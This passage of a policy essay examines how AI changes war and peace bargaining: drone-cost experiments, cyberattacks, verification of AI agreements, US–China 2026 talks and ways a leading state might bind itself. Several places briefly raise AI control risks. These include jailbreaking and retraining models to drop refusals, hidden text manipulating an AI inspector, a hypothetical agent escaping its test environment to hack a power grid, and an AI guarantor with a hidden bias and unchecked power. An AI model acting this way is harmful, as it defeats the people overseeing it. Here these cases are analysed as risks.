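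Support rose only to 4.06 when the article added that drones would put none of the country's own soldiers at risk. When it added that drone strikes had often killed civilians, support fell more than a point below the level for paratroopers. Political blame may therefore depend more on whom the weapons kill than on who operates them.

Even the small preference for drones may not come from the lower cost. People who hear that a government chose drones may infer, for example, that the mission would be especially dangerous for ground troops. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) tried to prevent such inferences in three experiments that extended work by Walsh and Marcus Schulzke on American opinion. They led respondents to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops depended on the weather. Support for the attack was then the same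 for both.

These surveys were about strikes on terrorists, who are much less able to retaliate than a rival state. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asked about sending aircraft into contested territory, which is closer to a dispute between states. Almost 70 percent of respondents were willing to send drones there, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. CNAS acknowledges in *Proliferated Drones* that its public sample of 259 Americans recruited online wasn't representative.

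Cheap weapons may also make it easier to keep a clash from escalating. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differ in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg tested the effect of the crew in seven wargames with 28 players who all had military experience.

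Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and none of them recommended military strikes. One of the four agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The other three teams learned that the aircraft's crew of four had died, and all three recommended strikes.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. However, the wargame's players were all on the American side, so nobody played the country that had fired the missile. In another wargame, he found that leaders might be more willing to shoot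 at a rival's drones because they expect less retaliation. In *Game of Drones*, he argues more broadly that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense.

That fits the evidence better than the simple claim that cheaper weapons cause wars. But the teams held back partly because they expected a strike to kill people and provoke a response, so it is less reassuring if AI also lowers the cost of larger attacks.

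### Credible threats and stronger defences

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2018) that cheap force can help a state get its way without fighting. Long wars test whether a state can keep going, she says, and drones make its threat to do so more believable. The usual view instead favours costly signals, such as sending troops.

Suppose A threatens war over a stake worth 1. A would win with probability 0.6, but fighting would cost it 0.70. B can ignore the threat, because war would leave A worse off by 0.10. If drones cut A's cost to 0.10, war is worth 0.50 to A, and B has a good reason to give way.

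Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017 and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed. Even experienced officers' opinions are weaker evidence than the behaviour of governments in real crises. According to Stanford's account of her research, the argument applies mainly to a state with armed drones facing one without them. Sterbenz and Trager argue that sending machines against a rival that can do great damage shows little willingness to suffer, so states will still have to put soldiers at risk to prove they are serious.

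When war costs less, a state is also tempted to threaten it more often. At a cost of 0.10, A could credibly threaten war over a stake worth only 0.2, because its expected gain from fighting, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, would exceed that cost. Sterbenz and Trager expect states with autonomous weapons to pursue minor disputes that they would once have left alone.

A state that loses little by striking has trouble convincing others that it won't strike. In an article quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto find that armed drones are a poor tool for coercing terrorists, partly because drones make assurances of restraint less convincing. The same commitment problem could arise between states. If A would lose almost nothing by attacking again, B may doubt that giving way will bring peace.

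Fearon's guess that AI favours the defender suggests the opposite. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he sees no reason why better targeting should help attackers more than defenders. He adds that defenders might get much more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

A strong enough defence could more than make up for cheaper fighting. Suppose A would win with probability 0.5 if it attacked and 0.7 if B did. With costs of 0.02 each, A keeps the peace if its share is at least 0.48, and B keeps it if A's share is no more than 0.72. The range of deals both would accept is 0.24 wide, wider than the 0.20 in the original example, where costs were much higher. Sterbenz and Trager worry about the reverse case, in which fast autonomous weapons could disable an enemy before it responded. Fearon's reasoning is more convincing for taking territory, while Sterbenz and Trager's is more convincing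 for attacks on command networks and air bases.

### Nuclear risk and small clashes

War between nuclear powers would remain very costly even if they fought only with machines. Suppose a war over a prize worth 1 carried a 1 percent risk of a nuclear exchange that would cost each side 100. That risk adds 1 to each side's expected cost. Cutting each side's battlefield costs from 0.10 to 0.02 would lower its total only from 1.10 to 1.02, and both sides would still rather give up the whole prize than fight.

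However, governments may think a small clash carries no such risk. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox, in which two states that are confident neither will start an all-out nuclear war may feel freer to fight at lower levels. James Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, argues that this confidence is misplaced because AI-enabled weapons speed up fighting and reduce human control over it. He illustrates this with two fictional crises over Taiwan that end in nuclear use, which show how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

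Scharre similarly worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate against each other the way trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but no one can do that in a war. The danger is greatest if leaders consider the price of the drones but overlook the chance of escalation. They would then act as though the bargaining range were narrow, even though they could lose far more in the conflict than the prize was worth.

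### Attacks that cost almost nothing

Covert cyberattacks lower the cost of using force the most. The attacker risks no soldiers and little money, and may escape blame and retaliation if the victim can't tell who was responsible.

As Mueller warned, deterrence by denial (making attacks unlikely to succeed) does little against an attacker with so little to lose. Success is worth 0.32 in the running example, so if an attempt costs 0.001, including expected retaliation, it is worth making even with a 1 in 300 chance of success.

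The attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, 50 attempts give it a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender works hard and cuts the chance per attempt to 1 percent, the attacker can restore its odds by making 100 attempts, which is not hard if AI agents do the work. Mueller notes that the defender pays for most of its protection in advance and has many places to protect, while the attacker can choose the weakest one. Heavy security may also slow the defender's own AI research.

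Repeated attempts give the defender more chances to identify the attacker. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of exposure over 50 attempts is 92 percent. Better tracing could therefore deter a patient attacker more than a modest improvement in defences would, provided the victim is willing to retaliate. Tracing also matters for any deal to stop the attacks. If neither government can tell who broke into its data centres, each can promise restraint and keep attacking, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

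## Whether AI agreements can be verified

A promise to limit an AI programme is worth more if the other side can check it. **Verification** is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections, satellite images or records that the other state hands over. It reveals private information, so a government is less likely to attack on suspicion. It also gives early warning of cheating, which lets the other side respond while the two are still evenly matched. A state that expects to be caught that early has less reason to cheat.

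Inspectors have to detect a violation before it shifts the balance of power. Suppose a secret AI project needs six months to do so, and inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding it each month. They would have an 82 percent chance of finding it in time. If faster AI research cut the project to three months, that chance would fall to 58 percent. Verification helps even less once a state has become dominant. Inspectors could report that it was breaking its promises, but its rivals could no longer make it stop.

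### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars. Two states could agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save a lot of money. Fear of secret cheating could explain why they don't, but a state can remove the other's fear by letting inspectors in, so we still have to explain why states so often refuse.

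"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

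In the running example, B, the rising state, gained 1.6 from an undetected AI programme that cost it 0.4, so A had to detect such a programme at least three times in four to deter B. Suppose A's spies and satellites would detect one only half the time. B can raise this figure by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors will also learn things that would help A in a war.

Without inspections, war is worth 2.9 to A and 1.9 to B. B can always expel the inspectors and fight on those terms, so A must leave B at least 1.9 and can keep at most 3.1 from peace. If what the inspectors learn raises A's chance of winning by m, war becomes worth 2.9 + 5m to A, because present and future prizes together are worth 5. A keeps the agreement only if

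2.9 + 5m ≤ 3.1,

so m can be at most 0.04.

In the table, each ten-point increase in the chance of detection raises A's chance of winning by one percentage point if inspections leak a little information, and by two if they leak a lot.

| Chance of detecting a secret programme | A's value from war, small leak | A's value from war, large leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no inspections) | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 70% | 3.00 | 3.10 |
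| 75% | 3.03 | 3.15 |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| 100% | 3.15 | 3.40 |

With the small leak, any detection rate from 75 to 90 percent works. With the large leak, B can't safely allow more than 70 percent and A can't accept less than 75, so no agreement is possible. Smaller losses from war make the problem worse. If each side lost 0.02 by fighting instead of 0.10, m could be at most 0.008, and even with the small leak, inspections would be unsafe at detection rates above 58 percent.

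Coe and Vaynman's full model runs over many rounds and lets A reward B for complying. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however much B could gain by cheating. With perfect inspections, A would see at once if B started to arm, and would be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. The obstacle is therefore a commitment problem, because A can't promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

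In their clearest case, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

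Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three case studies, including the Cold War, make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure counts all the arming in those races, whether or not this trade-off caused it. Other scholars blame domestic politics for many of the failures to reach agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them, which is plausible but hard to test.

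### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

The trade-off is worse when a banned activity looks like a permitted one, because inspectors have to look more closely, and when the activity takes place next to other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how these conditions affect cooperation over technologies with both civilian and military uses. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and the technology is used throughout both sectors.

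They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its code, its training data and the plans for using it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

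AI can also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a state could fit missiles to an AI-steered cargo ship that looks like any other.

Governments can choose to keep military technology distinct from civilian technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, to help them survive an attack, and launching space rockets from above ground. Observers could then easily tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that reason.

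Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and AI companies to create similar differences deliberately. Members might put a digital watermark in every military AI system, run these systems on special chips and separate networks, and audit each other's compliance. They would sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

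A watermark identifies only the systems a state is willing to declare. A state could hide an unmarked military system among civilian ones, and inspectors would again have to read the code. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early openness would make such deception harder later, as they think it did for Iran's nuclear programme.

They also say that a cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short, cheating would bring a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. If these conditions held, there would be much less reason to fear a preventive war even without a cartel. A cartel therefore looks more useful for managing ordinary military competition than for stopping a race that both sides think is winner-take-all.

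### Counting chips and watching data centres

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic mostly about models and code. Many technical proposals start with chips and buildings because these are physical objects, like warships.

In a chip count, factories would report how many AI chips they had made and who bought them. Each government would declare where its chips were, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample at each site against the records. These checks could detect whether a state had moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one. The count would reveal little about models, but an exact list of sites would help anyone planning to attack those sites. The method needs no new technology, so it is the closest to being usable in 2026. The hard part would be establishing how many chips each state already had.

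A count can miss chips that a state stockpiled before the agreement, smuggled in or made at an undeclared factory. The stricter the limit, the more these chips matter. If each side may keep a million chips, 50,000 hidden ones add only 5 percent to a cheater's total. But if both sides have agreed to stop training large models, 50,000 hidden chips could give the cheater a lead. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred requires less monitoring than a limit of zero.

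Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years 100,000 hidden chips could do what took 900,000 at the start. As the limit on chips tightened to offset these gains, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller stocks.

Monitoring a data centre goes further because it gives some idea of what the chips are doing. Large sites are already visible by satellite, but inspectors would go inside to measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. Meters could therefore detect some large training runs without reading any data, though they would also reveal how busy a company was and when it was training a new model.

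The meters are ordinary equipment, but their readings are harder to interpret reliably than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Much of the work is generating answers, so this kind of training can look like serving customers. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites with less data traffic between them than before. A hidden site with a few thousand chips might use no more electricity than an ordinary factory, which makes it much harder to find than a giant data centre.

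### Proving what a training run did

Researchers have proposed that developers keep a record of each training run for inspectors to check. The developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records the data used between copies. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that stops matching if the file is changed. Inspectors later repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run. If the repeated training turns one saved copy into the next, that part of the record is probably genuine.

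Checking a training run by repeating parts of it takes fairly little computing. Suppose a run has 10,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 at random will find at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time, using less than 1 percent of the original computing.

A record of a training run could show how much computing the run used and whether its data included, say, material for planning air strikes. But checking it by repeating the training requires the model and its data, which are the secrets a developer most wants to protect. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it, would avoid exposing them, but the published versions need far too much extra computing to cover a leading model's training.

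Even the simpler method is still at the research stage. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating a computation honestly doesn't give exactly the same result. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, and a cheater may be able to hide violations within it. Researchers have forged records that fooled early versions of the method.

A developer could also leave a training run out of the record. To catch this, inspectors would have to account for all the time every declared chip had been running, and they would still miss runs on undeclared chips. As algorithms improve, a run well under the agreed computing limit may also produce a model the limit was meant to prevent.

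### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could keep part of this record itself. A protected section would log how long the chip had been working and how many other chips it was connected to, then sign the log with a secret key. The chip could also help prove its location. If it answers a signal from a known station within one thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of the station, because no signal travels faster than light. These records could expose smuggled chips and large undeclared training runs.

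Chips that send reports abroad would also reveal a good deal to a rival about when and where a country was using its computing power. A government might suspect that such chips could also take orders from abroad, such as an order to shut down during a war. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having installed.

Many AI chips can already sign statements about the software they are running. But this feature mainly protects customers from outsiders, and in an arms agreement the likely cheater is the owner, who can take the chip apart in a laboratory. Researchers have used physical attacks to extract secret keys from comparable secure processors. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are another reason for caution. If a state could break the method a chip used to sign its statements,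 it could forge them. Chip designers would do well to use the newer post-quantum standards, but many older chips will stay in use, and some cannot sign statements. A state could move its secret work to those chips, and it would need fewer of them as algorithms improved.

### An inspector that gives only a verdict

An AI system could inspect one government's secret files and report to the other only whether the first had kept the agreement. The two governments would agree on a model and a list of questions, and put the model in a sealed computer at the inspected government's site. The model would examine code, training data and logs and give a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant", and then its memory would be erased. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on a similar device, which measures the radiation from a warhead but shows inspectors only a green or red light.

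If it worked, this would directly address Coe and Vaynman's problem, because A could detect more cheating without learning how to win a war. In the example, an inspector that leaked nothing would make even 100 percent detection safe for B. Such an inspector could also detect violations that no meter would show, such as a supposedly civilian model that a company had trained to plan attacks. A would still have to ask only a small number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million.

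An AI model that can find weaknesses in expert-designed cryptography can probably understand a rival's training code, but getting two hostile governments to trust the same inspector may be much harder. B would worry that the model was secretly passing information to A, and A would worry that B had doctored the files or hidden text in them that manipulated the model. Neither could settle this by examining the model's weights, because researchers can't yet reliably predict from the weights how a model will behave. Shared AI inspection therefore isn't ready for use between rivals in 2026.

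Secrecy makes such a verdict safe but less useful. If the AI found B "not compliant", B could say that it had made a mistake, and A would have no evidence to show its allies. The AI would also examine only the computers that B connected to it, so this method, like the others, depends on somebody finding any hidden chips. If both governments kept its tests up to date, the AI would handle new algorithms better than the other methods, because it could judge what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it.

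### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions verification.

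The plans became a little more definite before the leaders met again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). However, public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

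Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase could cover a lot or very little. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. They also did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Those disputes matter for verification because an agreement based on counting chips would need both governments to cooperate on chips.

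Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and no public account of the understanding describes inspections.

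An understanding that humans must approve strikes would be very hard to verify. From the outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched alone, and a state could remove the need for human approval by changing a setting. But the understanding may need less checking than a limit on chips, because governments have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. States would be more tempted to break it if a war moved so fast that waiting for a person meant losing.

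The incident channel doesn't verify anything either, since each government decides what to report. It could still prevent an accidental war. If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to tell Beijing that this was not an attack. But a government that had attacked would send the same message, so Beijing would have reason to believe Washington only if other evidence supported the claim.

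Shared testing methods could be more useful for later agreements. Two governments that wanted to limit AI capabilities would first have to agree on how to measure them, and they can start that work without letting anyone into their data centres.

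## Whether a state that leads in AI could bind itself

A state that is about to win an AI race has to promise not to subdue its rivals once nobody can stop it. Inspectors can check whether a state is keeping a promise today, but not whether it will keep this one later. The state would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it, because doing so might save it from an attack.

In bargaining theory, a leading state's promise is credible if the state would lose more than it gained by breaking it, if it no longer has the means to break it, or if it has already handed over what it promised. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might meet the first two conditions. In the strategy they call restraint, the United States would keep developing AI but show that it wouldn't use AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it easily could. They see restraint as serving the United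 States' own interests. At times during the Cold War, the United States likewise arranged its nuclear forces to maintain stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### How much reassurance does a rival need?

In Patell and Guest's model, the rival can start a preventive war, which costs it c, or wait and risk subjugation, which costs it a larger amount V. If p is the probability that the leader will subjugate it, the rival waits when pV ≤ c, or

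p ≤ c / V.

This condition was derived for the danger that a peaceful government later turns aggressive, but it applies to any source of doubt. Suppose the rival would lose 1 from war and 10 from subjugation, so that it waits if p, the probability of subjugation, is at most 10 percent. To subjugate the rival, the leader must gain a decisive advantage and then choose to abuse it.

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of abuse at which the rival still waits |
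|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader would abuse an advantage. If the rival is sure that the leader will gain one, it will wait only if assurances lower this figure to 10 percent. If it thinks the leader has an even chance of gaining one, lowering the figure to 20 percent is enough. In the third row, the rival would wait without any assurances. Patell and Guest find that restraint is very hard to demonstrate to a rival that is sure the leader will gain an advantage, but more useful with a rival that is unsure, which they consider the more realistic case. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise also needs to hold only until then.

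An assurance strong enough to prevent a war may still not prevent sabotage, which costs the rival much less.

### Why gestures prove so little

Suppose the leader would also lose 1 from a war, and that subjugating the rival would be worth 5 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would give up as much as 1 to convince the rival of its good intentions, because it would avoid that loss. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 6, because it would avoid the same loss and also hopes to gain 5 later. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it made.

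A penalty that falls due only if the leader breaks its promise works better, because it can make even an aggressive leader behave. In this example it has to be at least 5, the whole gain from domination. (Patell and Guest find that such a penalty can also reveal the leader's motives in one case. If an aggressive leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would sooner fight now, it will refuse a penalty of 6 or more, and the refusal gives it away.)

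A penalty large enough to bind the leading state is hard to find. AI might make that state so rich that a sum which looks crippling today would seem trivial later. Governments also change, so even a rival that trusts the current president has to worry about the next one, or about how so much power would change anyone who held it. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because it gives the rival a chance to notice a change in the leading state's intentions.

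### Public promises and domestic law

A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gains from breaking it. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their cooperation.

Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a sudden attack, though Patell and Guest show that the effect of a law would depend heavily on its wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Presidents must normally report covert operations to the congressional intelligence committees before they begin, but exceptions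 could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. Congress could close these gaps and demand more oversight of secret weapons programmes. However, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were nearly ready.

A promise by the American government would also have to cover American companies. Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

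Laws like these make an attack slower and politically riskier, but they leave the weapons in place, and a later Congress can repeal them. They might persuade a rival to wait if it was already close to doing so, but not one that expected the worst.

### Hostages and outside guarantors

The leader could instead put something valuable within other states' reach. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

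This penalty depends on the host rather than on voters. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower the host, which would have to destroy the chips before the United States took them back. The deposit would also have to grow with the American economy. Patell and Guest mention depositing historical artefacts, which AI wouldn't make more plentiful. An alliance's promise to defend the rival would have the same weakness, because it is worth little if the leader can defeat the alliance too.

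A machine could take the guarantor's place. For example, a switch could cut the power to crucial American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, because under it a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch on military computers would be much more dangerous, because an enemy might trigger it with a false signal. The United States could also build new systems without the switch.

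Mutual assured AI malfunction requires leaving American data centres exposed to attack, which would let the rival itself punish the United States for breaking a commitment. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that this vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour. He thinks the size and private ownership of the American AI industry would make such vulnerability hard to arrange.

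Timing may be a bigger difficulty. The rival can threaten the data centres while the leader is still building its system, but once the system is finished, the leader could move it somewhere safe or block the attack. Vulnerable data centres therefore give the rival a way to stop the leader from winning, but little control over what the leader does after it wins.

### Sharing power before the race is over

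*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of assurance. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state gives up some of its lead or shares it. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it can get as far ahead as it likes but promises not to threaten other states' independence. It might, for instance, promise not to develop weapons that would defeat their nuclear deterrents.

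Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it lets them keep most of the gains. But nobody can list in advance every technology that might threaten a deterrent, and by the time an unforeseen one appeared, a lagging state would be too far behind to bargain well. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance of power while they still have leverage. This fits Chadefaux's result that a rising state can keep the peace by giving up future strength when a promise not to use that strength would fail.

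The leader could share its best models as it developed them. Secure chips would let the rival use a model privately without being able to copy it, and the leader could not take the model back. But a shared model might be out of date within a year, so the rival would still have to trust the leader to share the next one. Mueller points out that sharing also makes the rival more capable of attacking.

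A veto over each other's computing would last longer. Each side's AI chips could require a licence that the other side had to keep renewing, so a state that fell behind could threaten to shut down much of the leader's computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware for this as part of a wider plan to add mechanisms to AI chips that act as a "trusted third party" between states, checking and enforcing agreed rules. A state that made its own chips could escape the veto by producing new ones without the mechanism, but its rivals would have some time to react. Patell and Guest note that the technology may need several more years of work. Each side might also be tempted to shut down the other's chips first in a crisis.

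### AI systems that refuse to help

A leader would lose the means to break its promise if all its AI systems refused to help subdue other countries. AI companies already write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their systems should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other states' sovereignty. As a statement of intent this would be cheap and slightly useful. As a guarantee, it faces several problems:

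- Users can often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
- Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.
- The rival would have to be sure that the leader had no secret model without the restriction.
- A model that refused to design weapons could still do ordinary research that led to them.
- It could also help build a successor that didn't refuse.

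Developers might try to build AI systems that would help create successors only if those successors had the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this could make it impossible to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong, and could also make bad principles permanent.

Limits on particular weapons look more practical. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace. It would only have to detect its location, which is much easier than determining whether an enemy had attacked first. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the leading state's arsenal and that state couldn't secretly remove them.

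### How a jointly owned AI would treat its owners

If two states own an AI system together, they have to decide how much weight it gives to each owner's interests. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that fixing the weights at the start, for example at half each, is generally inefficient when the owners have different beliefs. Inefficient here means that another policy would make one owner better off, by that owner's own expectations, without making the other worse off.

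In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at zero. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

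More generally, an efficient system multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the system has since observed. For owners A and B, the ratio of their weights becomes

(w_A / w_B) × (P_A / P_B),

where w_A and w_B are the starting weights, and P_A and P_B are the probabilities that each had given to those observations. Suppose two states start with equal weights, and A gave each event that followed a 60 percent chance while B gave it 40 percent. After five such events A has about 88 percent of the weight, and after ten it has about 98 percent. The weights stay fixed only if both owners make the same predictions.

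Both states may sign such a contract gladly, since each expects to be proved right. But if the cake is red, Bob gets nothing, and like the loser of an unenforced lottery, he will break the agreement if he expects to gain anything by doing so. Critch and Russell note that the contract depends on the owners' willingness to uphold it "after its implicit bets have been settled". The risk of a broken agreement is greatest between mutually optimistic states, because they disagree most about the future and so would place the largest bets.

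The theorem also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes. Governments have an incentive to misrepresent their beliefs, and they might try to bring about the events they had bet on. Without an outside enforcer, a fixed split may be the better contract. Alice and Bob would each expect to get 7 less, but both would have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

### AI systems as guarantors

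Inside a country, courts and police enforce contracts. States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government, but rival powers have never trusted anyone with enough force to control them all.

Advanced AI might give a leading state a way to bind itself. The United States and China could build AI systems together and give them control of enough weapons to punish whichever government broke an agreement. The two governments could keep the model weights in joint custody and transfer control of the weapons in small steps. They might agree to this if the alternative was a war or a race that either could lose, and the idea might seem less strange once their own armed forces depended heavily on AI.

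An AI guarantor strong enough to defeat both states could solve the leader's commitment problem, but it would create a new one because the guarantor would have a decisive strategic advantage. The states would have to trust it before they could safely test how it used that power. Either government might have hidden a flaw that made the guarantor favour that government, and examining the model's weights can't yet rule this out. If the guarantor turned out to be untrustworthy, it might be too late for the states to take back the weapons they had given it. Even a reliable guarantor could permanently enforce a settlement that benefited the current rulers and harmed everyone else.

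A leading state has less reason to agree to bind itself the closer it gets to winning. Both governments would probably have to commit while the outcome was still uncertain, which may be before anyone has built an AI they could trust to uphold the agreement.

### Assurance or resilience?

Some researchers at RAND would rely less on the leader's promises. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He would still have both pledge not to attack the other's AI programme, but he puts more weight on resilience, with the United States hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities, protecting critical infrastructure and preparing society to keep working through disruptions. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks kept the peace because each side could retaliate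 after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want to prepare for any course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience would also help a lagging rival. In the model above, it lowers V, the harm that the leader could do. If V fell from 10 to 4, the rival would accept a 25 percent risk of abuse instead of 10 percent. It wouldn't have to trust the leader any more than before, and a new government in the leading state couldn't easily cancel the protection. A leader worried about a preventive attack therefore has some reason to let its rival strengthen its nuclear forces and computer networks. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence can survive advanced AI, the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation, which would protect it far better than holding any data centre hostage.

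Making AI facilities resilient conflicts with leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He adds that most ways of protecting AI facilities give a state little extra power to attack, and that better ways of tracing attacks improve stability under either approach. Protection seems the better choice, because exposed data centres would stop restraining the leader when the rival most needed that restraint.

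Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, which would give both states time to prepare. If it came within months, a lagging state might not have its defences ready. It would then have to rely on the leader's assurances when it had the most reason to doubt them.

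## Whether AI-aided intelligence and forecasting could prevent wars

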